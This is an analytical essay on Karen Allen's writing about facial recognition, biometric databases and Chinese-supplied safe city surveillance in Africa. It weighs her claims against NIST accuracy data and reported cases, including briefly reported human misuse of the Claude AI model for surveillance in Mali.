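# Karen Allen on surveillance technology, facial recognition and digital authoritarianism in Africa

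## Who is Karen Allen, and what has she written about surveillance?

Karen Allen is a former BBC foreign correspondent who has written since 2019 on emerging threats for the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a policy research organisation in Pretoria, South Africa. She mainly argues that cameras, face-matching software and identity databases are spreading in Africa faster than the law and oversight needed to restrain them. In *Future of facial recognition technology in Africa*, Allen (2020) wrote that the speed of digital innovation "threatens to outpace the law and the lawmakers". She made much the same complaint in *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), which contrasts the pace at which AI becomes available with "regulatory lethargy".

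She does not oppose the technology as such. She accepts that it can reduce fraud and may open public services to people whom officials once turned away for lack of papers, but she worries about who controls the data and what they later do with it. Her main pieces are five short articles, one research paper, one policy report and a co-written op-ed. In several of them, surveillance is only part of the subject.

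Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as a face, fingerprint or iris, used to identify a person. Many African governments now collect them for identity cards, voter rolls and border checks, often in a central biometric database, a single national store of identity records that many agencies can search. Tony Roberts, who co-edited a study of these schemes, explained in Polity's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa* (2026) that machines can read digital IDs, unlike paper documents, so an authority with an internet connection can identify or verify millions of people instantly and from a distance.

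A safe city system, which some vendors call a "smart city" system, is a package of networked cameras, face or number-plate recognition and a police control room, often sold with a loan. The Chinese company Huawei and the Kenyan telecoms operator Safaricom set one up in Kenya. The American privacy group EPIC reports in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* that the cameras there rely on biometric data from several sources and feed databases that the security authorities run. It objects that nobody has the means to audit the data or the algorithms.

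Digital authoritarianism is when governments use digital technology to watch, censor or repress their populations. The broadcaster RNZ, in *Africa urged to wake up to growing state surveillance threat* (2021), described it as "internet control, surveillance and censorship". Allen uses slightly different terms. She and a co-author have written of "illiberal regimes". She has used "cyber nationalism" for the way foreign monitoring equipment may make pervasive surveillance seem normal. She has also mentioned "digital dictatorships", a phrase she credits to "some scholars".

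### Career and institute

Allen spent 25 years at BBC News. The World Bank's *Karen Allen* profile lists postings in Kenya, South Africa and Afghanistan, and assignments in Libya, Iraq and Haiti. Towards the end of her BBC career she took a master's degree in international relations and contemporary war at King's College London, where she is a visiting fellow in the Department of War Studies. She joined the ISS in June 2019 as senior research adviser on emerging threats in Africa. By January 2022 she was a consultant there, and the institute's *ISS Staff and Consultants* page still listed her as one in November 2026. Her other subjects include drones, cybercrime and online disinformation.

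She is also affiliated with Stellenbosch University in South Africa, whose *Cyber Researchers* page lists her as a research fellow and an independent consultant to several organisations. The same page lists Nathaniel (Nate) Allen of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an American institution. The two are easy to confuse because he also writes about technology and security in Africa, and Karen Allen cites him in her work.

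Jakkie Cilliers and PB Mertz founded the ISS in 1991 as the Institute for Defence Policy, when South Africa was still under apartheid and its soldiers and liberation fighters were arguing over the future of the army. Cilliers was a former lieutenant colonel who had resigned from the South African Defence Force for political reasons. The institute took its present name in 1996. According to its own *How we work*, it is now a non-profit trust with regional offices in Addis Ababa, Dakar, Nairobi and Yaoundé, and it provides research, training and technical assistance to governments and civil society.

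Donors provide nearly all of the Institute for Security Studies' income. In its annual review for 2024, the institute reported about 342.5 million rand in donations and roughly 12 million rand in other income. On its home page in 2026, it thanks a core group of funders made up of the European Union, the governments of Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, the Open Society Foundations and Germany's Hanns Seidel Foundation. The United States government, through its aid agency USAID, was on the 2024 list but is no longer on the home page. Readers may reasonably keep the mainly European funding in mind, since Allen writes a good deal about Chinese vendors. She has also criticised American technology companies, writing that they project the values of their home country onto places they understand poorly.

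### The writings, from 2020 to 2026

Allen's published work on facial recognition began in June 2020, when she chaired an ISS webinar, *The future of facial recognition tech in Africa*. The COVID-19 pandemic was speeding up the use of remote and contactless identity checks, and the panel discussed whether African states had sufficient safeguards against arbitrary use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. The speakers were Brett van Niekerk, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of KwaZulu-Natal; Renée Cummings, a criminologist and AI consultant; and Gur Geva, who runs iiDENTIFii, a South African facial authentication company.

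The July article grew out of that discussion. Several American companies had just withdrawn facial recognition products after the killing of George Floyd, and Allen asked in *Future of facial recognition technology in Africa* whether leaders south of the Sahara had taken note. It is a short commentary for ISS Today, the series that carries most of her articles. The South African news site Daily Maverick republishes the series. In the commentary, Allen names hacking, loss of privacy and algorithmic bias as the main harms, and mentions Huawei's cameras in Uganda.

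Four months later, Allen published her one research paper on the subject, written with Isel van Zyl, then a research officer at the ISS. *Who's watching who?* (2020) mapped the use of biometric technology in sub-Saharan Africa through case studies of Kenya and South Africa. Allen and van Zyl were concerned with what happens once governments and companies store biometric data in networks. The dangers include function creep (the use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it) and theft by criminal groups for profit. The emphasis on crime fits the paper's publisher, ENACT, an EU-funded programme on organised crime in Africa that the ISS runs with INTERPOL and the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime. The paper appeared with a warning that African countries with weak regulation "could become testing grounds for emerging biometric technologies".

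In April 2021, Allen returned to the image of a testing ground in *Africa could become a testing ground for tech-enabled social engineering*, this time asking how far technology can shape what people believe and how they vote. She argued that shops' CCTV, voter registration and driving-licence applications all produce personal data, and that someone who combines those data with a record of what people do online can aim messages at narrow groups. Her main example was Kenya, where incendiary ethno-nationalist messages flooded WhatsApp groups around the 2017 election.

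Most of that reasoning comes from Eleonore Pauwels, a researcher on AI and security at the Global Center on Cooperative Security. Allen had heard her speak at a webinar the month before and credits her throughout. Pauwels had already argued in the SSRC's *Converging Technologies in Africa* that AI combined with facial, biometric and emotion recognition allows "new forms of political, social, and behavioral engineering". Allen added her own suggestion that monitoring equipment from foreign suppliers such as China can impose new surveillance norms, meaning shared expectations about how much state surveillance is acceptable. She had little evidence for this at the time, and said there was scope for much more research on the role of foreign actors.

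Later in 2021, Pauwels and Allen co-wrote *Digital arms race*, an op-ed for Daily Maverick ahead of elections in Ethiopia and Zambia. They asked what safeguards could stop governments and political consultancies from turning population databases against the people in them. The language is much stronger than in Allen's solo articles. They wrote that AI combined with biometrics and facial recognition "is already helping the leadership of illiberal regimes impose surveillance and repression", and that China's model of algorithmic surveillance could be used for ethnic profiling in countries with ethnic violence. It is hard to tell how much of this is Allen's, because the references to "digital bodies and minds" and the concern about automated ethnic profiling both go back to *The Anatomy of Information Disorders in Africa*, a report Pauwels wrote in 2020 for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German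 political foundation.

During 2022 Allen turned from surveillance systems to who writes the rules for them. *Cyber diplomacy and Africa's digital development*, her longest solo piece, came out in January and asks how African states could gain more say in international negotiations over cyberspace. One regional official told her that the cyber superpowers regard Africans as "junior partners". Perhaps a page is about surveillance. She treats the export of surveillance norms as one way states exercise power, alongside control of infrastructure and of access to data. She also traces part of the rush to build biometric databases to a well-meant United Nations development target, legal identity for everyone, and notes that such databases raise questions of data security, sovereignty and dependence on foreign powers.

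In June of that year, in *Controlled or free internet?*, she asked how far African governments should control the internet and why the continent had no common position on it. The article is mostly about shutdowns. Near the end, she cites facial recognition as an example of technology whose built-in biases do not reflect local populations. She also reports a fear that reliance on Chinese networks will entrench the habit of state control.

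Allen's next relevant article appeared two and a half years later and focused on AI itself. South Africa had published a national AI policy framework in October 2024, and in December Allen (2024) asked what regulation the country needed. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa*, she raises concerns about who owns data held in foreign data centres, what biases imported systems carry, and how deepfakes (synthetic recordings or images of real people) affect elections. She also wants clarity on how much data the government collects and for what purpose, but this is now one concern among several. Her 2025 study with Christopher Nehring, *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa*, continued this shift towards AI.

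Allen's October 2026 article combines the two halves of her work. It responds to a threat report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and asks what the misuse of such models means for Africa. By her account, people had used Claude to profile opposition figures in Mali and to write batches of 50 tweets that would pass for spontaneous opinion before Kenya's 2027 election. She also returns to street cameras, which attackers might break into with the help of AI.

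Allen's focus has changed considerably since 2020. Her early articles deal with equipment that a government or company must buy, install and connect to a database. By 2026 she is describing a general-purpose service that can help with both profiling and persuasion. She lists users including state propaganda bodies, their proxies, criminals, businesses and politically motivated individuals. A rule about who may buy cameras would not cover most of these users.

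### How she works

Allen still works much as a correspondent does. She brings together experts, quotes them, adds other people's research and says what she thinks policymakers should learn from it. She rarely measures anything herself. The cyber diplomacy report comes closest to original fieldwork. She held closed roundtables and separate meetings for it, and nearly 20 experts contributed, including officials, diplomats, academics and members of civil society. Closed meetings are a good way to hear what diplomats will not say in public, but they also prevent outsiders from checking who said what or how many other participants agreed.

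Readers therefore have to trace her factual claims to their sources, which vary in quality. In the July 2020 article, for example, the view that one-to-one authentication is less open to abuse than a search of a whole database comes from Geva, whose company sells authentication. Allen names him and his firm, so readers can allow for his commercial interest. In the 2022 report, she writes that Huawei and Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer, have positioned themselves as cheaper than their competitors, and that they "are rapidly dominating the surveillance industry in Africa". The note to the first statement refers to a web page about the importance of identity documents for development, published by IDEMIA, a French rival of the two companies. The second statement has no note. Her remark that vendors have access to Zimbabwe's data comes from a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, and she attributes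 the report's phrase "norm colonisation" to civil rights groups, citing a 2019 piece in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*. None of this makes the claims false, but citing Allen for them adds no evidence beyond what her sources contain.

The 2026 article is more accurate when checked against its source. Allen writes that hackers using Claude broke into a North African government technology authority and exposed over 300,000 national identity records and data on more than 500,000 companies. Both figures match Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Her passage on the break-in does not mention the group responsible, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. She also writes that the company disrupted most of the campaigns it found, whereas Anthropic states that it disrupted the activity in every case.

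## How does facial recognition work, and what harms does Allen see in it?

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) explains how facial recognition software works. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which tests these products. The software first finds the face in the camera image and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match.

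Each developer has its own scale for the score. In Grother's example, two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart scored 6803.72 on one company's 2024 algorithm and 0.4118 on another's 2025 algorithm, and both were strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pair. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

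The owner of the system chooses the threshold. Raising it reduces false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, but also makes the software miss more genuine matches. Two police forces could therefore buy the same product and get very different results by setting different thresholds. Investigators have often used no threshold and instead had the software return a fixed number of the closest faces, say eight, for an officer to choose from. If the person they want is not in the database, every face returned will be of someone else.

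The best software is now very accurate. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of himself. They ranked him first even when the photograph showed him in full profile. Such results depend on a recent algorithm, a stored photograph that is not too old and an image without serious flaws. Very small faces in an image are a particular problem because they can produce high similarity scores between strangers, and a street camera is much more likely than a passport desk to capture them.

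### Authentication, recognition and consent

In her July 2020 article for the Institute for Security Studies, Allen distinguishes two uses of this process. Facial authentication is a one-to-one check that a face matches a claimed identity, such as the photo on an ID card. Facial recognition is a one-to-many search that compares a face with a database to find out who the person is. Geva, the vendor she cites, considers authentication safer because it requires prior consent.

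Authentication does have advantages, but they have little to do with consent. Someone who holds an ID card up to a phone usually knows they are being checked, and the software can compare the face with the card without searching a national database. Mistakes also tend to do less harm. When NIST published a large study of the subject in 2019, Grother explained that a missed match in a one-to-one check may be a mere inconvenience, such as a phone that does not unlock on the first try. A false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

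People who would lose a phone line or a welfare payment by refusing biometric registration have hardly agreed to it freely. In *Biometrics and digital identification systems in Africa*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Sani (2025) writes that Tanzania and Uganda require biometric registration for mobile connections. Roberts writes in Polity that governments more broadly are increasingly imposing biometric IDs and using them to decide who gets services. A failed match may also have serious consequences for people who depend on those services.

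People also cannot consent to systems they have never heard of. Sani cites a survey in three countries in which only 38% of respondents knew that their government had bought biometric, facial recognition or AI systems. Allen acknowledges the difficulty later in the same article, writing that opting out "isn't really possible" as health surveillance and biometric technology converge. Few people are likely to post pictures online expecting police to search them. Allen also discusses Clearview AI, an American company accused of collecting billions of faces from social media and other websites and selling police access to them.

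### Why rare errors produce many false alerts

Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on a watchlist. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and the police have a watchlist of 1,000 faces. The system makes 100 million comparisons and, at a false match rate of one in a million, produces about 100 false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist are in the crowd and the system finds nine of them, the police receive about 109 alerts, of which nine, or about 8%, are correct.

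NIST does the same calculation for a casino with 500 known cheats on its list and 10,000 visitors a day. At the same false match rate, staff can expect five false alerts a day. The calculation doesn't apply to every product, since some algorithms search in other ways and keep their false alarm rate roughly steady as the list grows. For the others, false alerts rise with the length of the list. According to the Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022), the security company Bidvest Protea Coin was working on a system with 48,000 mugshots. A list of that size would raise the false alerts in the earlier example from 100 to nearly 5,000, unless the operator raised the threshold and accepted more missed matches.

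The false match rate is also unlikely to be the same for everybody. If it is ten times higher for a group that makes up a fifth of the crowd, that group would account for 200 of the 280 false alerts. If a vendor has tuned its software on faces from another continent, the higher rate could apply to the whole crowd.

| Who has the tenfold higher rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
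|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| A fifth of the crowd | 280 | 9 | 3% |
| The whole crowd | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

These calculations assume that the higher rate applies to comparisons with every face on the watchlist. In NIST's tests, the software confused people of the same sex and region of birth far more often than people who differed in either, so the number of false matches also depends on who is on the list.

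An officer can check each alert before acting on it, but people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. Grother considers software far better at it, especially when the human is tired, rushed, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. He cites Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after facial recognition misidentified them.

### Bias

Allen wrote in 2020 that studies had repeatedly shown a high error rate for people of colour. That was a fair summary of the research at the time, but it did not separate false matches, where the system matches two different people, from misses, where it fails to match two images of the same person. NIST's 2019 study found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, and were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. Miss rates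 varied much less, often by a factor below three. Biometric Update's *Report indicates facial biometric accuracy improving but image quality could help further* describes research from the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame that found African Americans generally had more false matches but fewer misses.

A missed match on a watchlist system lets a suspect walk on, but a false match may lead the police to stop an innocent passer-by. West and East Africans were therefore among the groups most exposed to false matches, the error that harms bystanders most.

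Some developers have reduced these gaps since 2019, but the gaps still varied widely between products in NIST's results from December 2025. The agency searched a database of about 350,000 people for people born in four regions. It set each algorithm's threshold so that two in every thousand searches for Eastern European women produced a false alarm. One algorithm's estimated false match rate for West African women was about four times its rate for European women. Another's was about 60 times its rate for European women and 125 times its rate for European men.

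False match rates also vary with age. NIST reports that one algorithm had a nominal rate of three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Its actual rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur even between excellent photographs, so better cameras would not eliminate them. One possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Missed matches depend more on the photograph. For instance, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can capture a tall person at an awkward angle.

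Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are cleaner than those from real deployments. The agency accepts this, but replies that the gap in false matches appears even with good images, and that bad ones may widen or narrow it depending on the algorithm. Its tests use border and application photographs, so they do not measure how any system performs on an African street. Allen's warning about bias still holds, but a government needs to know which algorithm it is buying to judge how serious the problem is.

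### Hacking and central databases

Allen relies largely on Brett van Niekerk, the cybersecurity specialist from her 2020 webinar, for her discussion of hacking. He pointed out that biometric systems run on computer networks, so intruders can leak, alter or steal the data stored in them. Allen adds that a thief could use a stolen identity "almost as a digital balaclava" to get into a building, a computer network or a bank account. She worries most about centralisation, as in Kenya's proposed Huduma Namba digital ID, which she says creates a "single point of failure". When many agencies rely on the same database, one break-in can expose everyone in it.

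A central database can hold a person's face, fingerprints and irises alongside their name, address and ID number. If the data is stolen, the face may be the least valuable part to a thief. Grother notes that anyone can get a picture of a face from social media or by taking a photograph in public, whereas fingerprints and irises are hard to obtain. After a theft, the database's owner can issue a new ID number but not a new fingerprint.

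Allen's October 2026 article for the Institute for Security Studies describes a recent breach of a government technology authority in a North African country that Anthropic does not name. The authority was an unusual target for the suspected Russian spies responsible, who concentrated on Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

The breach partly supports Allen's argument. An intrusion at one institution gave the attackers two large sets of records, one about people and the other about companies. But Anthropic does not mention faces or fingerprints, and the 300,000 or so identity records exposed are far too few to cover the population of any North African country. The breach is evidence about concentrated government data in general, not about the theft of a national biometric database. allAfrica's *Millions of Africans Locked Out of Services* also quotes a study of digital-ID schemes that found "examples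 of massive data breaches".

Sani argues that keeping the data in separate systems also increases the risk of fraud, because people have to hand over the same sensitive information repeatedly. Databases can also harm people without being hacked. The Datafication and Digital Rights in East Africa Network describes Kenyan citizens who were registered in two databases and whom the authorities regarded as neither citizens nor refugees.

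### Function creep

Function creep is the reuse of data or equipment for a new purpose. It can happen even when a system works correctly and nobody has broken into it, and more accurate cameras make it easier. It is a central concern of Allen and van Zyl's 2020 paper on Kenya and South Africa. They accept that biometric data can reduce fraud and data theft, and that using data more efficiently can speed up economic development. But they think data collected to confirm who people are may in time help to predict what they will do.

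In her July 2020 article, Allen names two forms of function creep, identifying protesters and tracking opposition politicians, which she says had been reported in Uganda. The Pulitzer Center found a clear example of the first in South Africa. During student protests against high tuition fees in 2016, the company NEC XON took protesters' faces from photos and videos on WhatsApp and social media and compared them with universities' databases of student ID photos. Jan Erasmus, who leads the company's surveillance business, said the company wanted to find out whether the protesters were students and to prevent property damage. He said that most turned out not to be students, and that the company did not help the police with surveillance when protests broke out again in 2021.

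The company that ran the search reported it, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened. The search also weakens Geva's argument about consent. Universities normally take ID photos so that students can prove who they are, but these photos became a database in which a company could search for strangers, and agreeing to an ID photo gave students no control over that use.

There are signs of this elsewhere. The study that allAfrica reported found that some countries use personal data to watch and target peaceful critics and opposition leaders. Sani found that biometric systems increasingly combine electoral and civil identity data. By his count, 49 African countries have at least one biometric system and 35 use biometrics in elections. These figures don't measure how many governments misuse the data.

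### From identification to profiling

In their 2021 op-ed, Pauwels and Allen move from identification, which establishes who a person is, to profiling, which sorts people by what they are like or what they might do. They argue that governments and companies can extract sensitive details from a range of online population databases and use them to target ethnic and socioeconomic groups. These details include ethnic background, political affiliation, education, wealth, location and phone number. Joining the databases makes each of them more revealing. For example, a phone number reveals little on its own, but it can connect a voter's record to a social media account.

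One example is iSentry, software that looks for "abnormal behaviour" on the streets of Johannesburg. The Pulitzer Center's reporters watched it in use in a private security company's control room. The software analyses 100 hours of footage from each camera to learn what is normal there, then flags anything unusual. Operators can add fixed rules, such as a line that nobody should cross. While the reporters watched, it flagged a man for running, a woman for standing in a hall while texting and another woman for walking too close to a car. The operator dismissed all three alerts. If the operator had passed one on, a dispatch team could have sent a guard or called the police.

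Independent evidence supports what Pauwels and Allen say iSentry does, but the software is a weak example of profiling because it reacts to unusual movement and does not need to identify who is moving. Vumacam, whose camera network uses iSentry, says it does not use facial recognition. However, its number-plate readers can follow a car across the city, which comes closer to tracking a person. Deciding what counts as normal on a given street is also not neutral, because the reporters found that the residents who can afford to pay for the surveillance are mainly white, while those who have no say in being watched are mainly Black.

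The op-ed gives less detail about its other examples. Pauwels and Allen write that facial and behaviour recognition tools in Zimbabwe have predicted people's movements and actions, but they do not explain who used the tools or how accurate the predictions were.

Their example from Kenya's 2017 election is better supported. They credit Robert Muthuri, a Kenyan expert, with finding that political parties linked voters' demographic information to social media profiles and phone numbers so that they could target messages within personal networks. In her own article that April, Allen wrote that parties had acquired personal data illegally, and referred readers to a report from Strathmore University's centre for intellectual property and information technology law. She is therefore relaying Kenyan research. It concerns demographic details and phone numbers, with no sign that anyone used faces or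 fingerprints, and neither article shows that the targeting changed how people voted.

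## Do foreign-supplied safe city systems help governments suppress dissent?

They can, and there is reasonable evidence that Uganda's police have used one against protesters. The evidence from other countries is weaker. Much of it concerns where governments put cameras, what their critics fear, or what happened to people the authorities may have traced by other means.

Allen claims that governments can turn safe city equipment on protesters and opponents, as she suggests with Huawei's cameras in Uganda. She also claims that imported equipment brings the supplier country's surveillance norms with it. These claims need different kinds of evidence, because a government could easily use the equipment against its opponents without any influence from abroad.

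### How a safe city deal works

A deal usually starts with a loan. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives a typical example, in which China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, lends a government $250 million on easy terms. In return, the government buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre built and serviced by one of two Chinese telecoms companies, Huawei or ZTE. African buyers have typically bought 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. Software in the control centre can compare the footage with identity registers, driving licences and telephone records.

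Kenya was one of the first African countries to buy such a system. Bulelani Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, traces the purchase to the 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall, in which Al-Shabaab gunmen killed dozens of people. The government wanted to show visibly that it was trying to prevent another attack, and a loan from China Eximbank paid for the system. While selling technology to the government, Huawei also agreed to advise on the national ICT plan and train civil servants, under a 2014 memorandum with Kenya's ICT authority that the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes.

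By 2016 Huawei had built a network connecting 1,800 cameras with 195 police bureaus. Coda Story reports that the cameras send data to national police headquarters and that the system was meant to give more than 9,000 officers real-time surveillance tools. TechArena (2016) listed its components as emergency-call handling and dispatch, a police radio network, video surveillance, and software for reading number plates and detecting violations. It did not list facial recognition, although Jili includes it among the system's promised features. The functions a police force has bought or switched on can't be determined from the name "safe city".

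Buying everything in one package is convenient for a government with little money and few engineers, but Jili argues that Kenya's hurried loan arrangements weakened competition, transparency and accountability. Wairagala Wakabi, who runs the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that buyers still depend on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades, and that parliaments and the public rarely know how the system works or who can see the data.

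Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) relays a report in the newspaper Canal de Moçambique that the Mozambican government ordered 450 cameras for Maputo and Matola without any rival bids. According to the newspaper, the contract went to a company owned by a son of former president Armando Guebuza, and he subcontracted the work to the Chinese company ZTE.

### The 2026 study of 11 countries

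In March 2026 Britain's Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network published *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, edited by Tony Roberts and Wakabi. The network has 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries. Its researchers examined systems that recognise faces or number plates in public spaces in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Open Society Foundation, which also funds Allen's institute, paid for the study, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

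The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on these systems. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together more than half of the total. The true total is certainly higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete ones for the other nine. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $350 per person, while Nigeria spent about $2. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of how closely a government can watch any one person.

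The researchers found that governments often used the systems to monitor opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters. They judged that none of the 11 countries had a legal framework able to balance security with rights, or an adequate way for people to get redress after an error. Wakabi wants governments to make sure they have "fully assessed" the systems' effects on human rights and to publish the results.

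The strength of the study's evidence for the finding on dissent varies by country. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI surveillance, including facial recognition, to identify activists and protesters and keep monitoring them after protests end. But in its summary of the research, Inter Press Service reports only that some groups and government critics in Zimbabwe fear that facial recognition is used to target them. Such fears may be well founded, but they are weaker evidence than a police record, a court case or an official's admission.

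Fear alone can also suppress dissent. Wakabi says that activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests because they expect the authorities to identify and arrest them later. A camera can have this effect even if its software is poor or nobody is watching the footage. The effect is hard to measure because researchers would have to find out who stayed at home and whether they did so because of cameras or the more familiar danger of police violence.

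### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Governments usually justify safe city systems as a way of fighting crime and terrorism. The 2026 study found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced either. Senegal and Zambia bought the systems even though, in the researchers' judgement, neither country had a terrorist threat or a serious crime problem.

Huawei has given a much more favourable account of Kenya. ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* reports the company's claim that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas the system covered, a figure from the Kenya Police annual report. The improvement does not seem to have lasted. The Africa-China Reporting Project cites national statistics showing 7,434 reported crimes in Nairobi in 2017, and EPIC reports that crime rose in both Nairobi and Mombasa in 2017 and 2018.

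These later figures do not disprove the 46% fall, because they cover whole cities and different years. Recorded crime can also rise when more victims go to the police. But Huawei's figure is weak evidence of what the cameras achieved. According to TechArena, Huawei delivered the project during 2015, so the comparison probably includes months when the system was not fully working. It also leaves out crime trends in similar areas without cameras, and whether offenders moved a few streets away.

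Weak results on crime do not prove that a government bought cameras to watch its opponents. Jili offers another explanation, that governments choose cameras because they are quick to install and easy for the public to see, while police reform is slow and politically difficult. But weak results do undermine the case for filming everyone, because the less a system prevents crime, the harder it is to justify the risk that officials will misuse it.

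### What is known about Uganda, Kenya and Mozambique

In 2019 Uganda agreed to buy a Huawei camera system with facial recognition for $126 million, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*. The police wanted it to reduce violent crime. The opposition party Forum for Democratic Change called it "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", and feared it would be used against demonstrators before the 2021 election. The system links 1,800 cameras to a national police command centre, according to The Observer (Uganda).

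In her July 2020 article for the Institute for Security Studies, Allen wrote only that the cameras could "potentially" track opposition politicians, and she did not describe a case where this had happened. Stronger evidence came four months later, when Quartz reported that the Ugandan police had confirmed using the Huawei system to track down people who took part in protests over the arrest of the presidential candidate Bobi Wine. Some protesters may have committed crimes, but the opposition had warned about this use.

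People often mention the cameras together with the Wall Street Journal's 2019 report that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Those allegations, which Huawei denied, concerned phones, private messages and social media accounts, so they are evidence about interception and the conduct of Huawei's staff, but not about street cameras. Human Rights Watch wrote in *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026) that state surveillance "continued to expand significantly", but that statement does not identify which technology the authorities used or against whom.

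For Kenya, the link between cameras and repression is mostly an inference. Young Kenyans led large protests in 2024 and 2025, at first against tax rises. The summary of the study in the law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) connects those protests with state surveillance but does not specify what kind. Police headquarters receives footage from central Nairobi, so officers may well have used it to find protesters. They could also have used phone records, social media posts or informants.

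The study's researchers found that Mozambique's government had put smart cameras where the political opposition is concentrated. Wakabi says this suggests targeting. That is a reasonable suspicion, but opposition supporters may live in crowded urban districts where any police force would want more cameras. A stronger test would check whether pro-government districts with similar populations and crime rates got fewer cameras.

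Modern Ghana's *Mozambique police accused of using spy networks to pursue government critics* reports that civil society groups accuse the security forces of abductions and killings after the disputed election of October 2024, with the criminal investigation service, Sernic, playing a central part. The alleged abuses are far graver than filming a crowd, but an accusation that the police used spy networks does not show that cameras led them to their victims. The 2016 reports about Mozambique also discussed the camera project together with a plan to tap phones, which is one way the two forms of surveillance become confused.

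### Mali and surveillance without cameras

Allen's October 2026 article for the Institute for Security Studies includes a case from Mali that involves no street cameras. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), one consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a surveillance system that collects data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) puts the case under the heading "Spyware in Mali", but Axios mentions only data from the operators, not software planted on phones.

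Allen writes that the AI was used to "target and profile opposition figures". The case is well supported, but it is less clear that the targets were opposition figures. Axios refers only to dossiers about people. Anthropic says in the introduction to its report that the cases include "surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents", but doesn't name a country there. Allen's link on the word "target" goes to a Human Rights Watch page about the Malian junta's crackdown on free expression. That crackdown makes it plausible that opponents were among the targets, but it is not evidence of whose names were in the system.

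The Mali system needed much less than a safe city does, because the phone companies had already collected the data and one person with an AI model could do work that once required a team. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target.

Axios reports that Anthropic banned every account involved in the surveillance operations. But the Malian government went on to run its platform on its own computers with other models. Withdrawing a service may not end the surveillance, especially when the customer can run another model itself.

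### Does imported equipment bring surveillance norms with it?

The Mali case also fits poorly with the idea that countries import surveillance norms from China along with the equipment. An American company supplied the AI model, objected to how it was being used and cut off access, but the government carried on. The most obvious explanation is that the Malian authorities already wanted to watch people.

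Allen raised the idea of imported norms in 2021, in her remarks on "cyber nationalism" and in her op-ed with Pauwels. In June 2022 she reported a similar fear about Chinese infrastructure such as 5G, and added that outside powers may want to impose their own norms on speech and surveillance for strategic reasons.

Officials who take a supplier's training may learn its methods and its view of what counts as a threat. EPIC reports that a delegation of South African members of parliament toured Shanghai's public security bureaus in 2018 to learn about digital policing. Botswana bought Huawei's safe city technology and later signed a law enforcement agreement with Beijing. Kenya's memorandum also includes advice and training from Huawei. Such contacts could influence officials, but they do not show that officials' views changed, still less that the public's did.

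Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar who studies China's role in African communications, has criticised this debate for relying on untested assumptions about Chinese technology. His criticism applies to Allen's articles, which do not compare attitudes or police practice before and after a purchase. A proper test would need that comparison, as well as similar countries that bought from another supplier or bought nothing. Without both, researchers cannot tell whether Chinese equipment made a government more intrusive or whether the government was already intrusive and sought the equipment for that reason.

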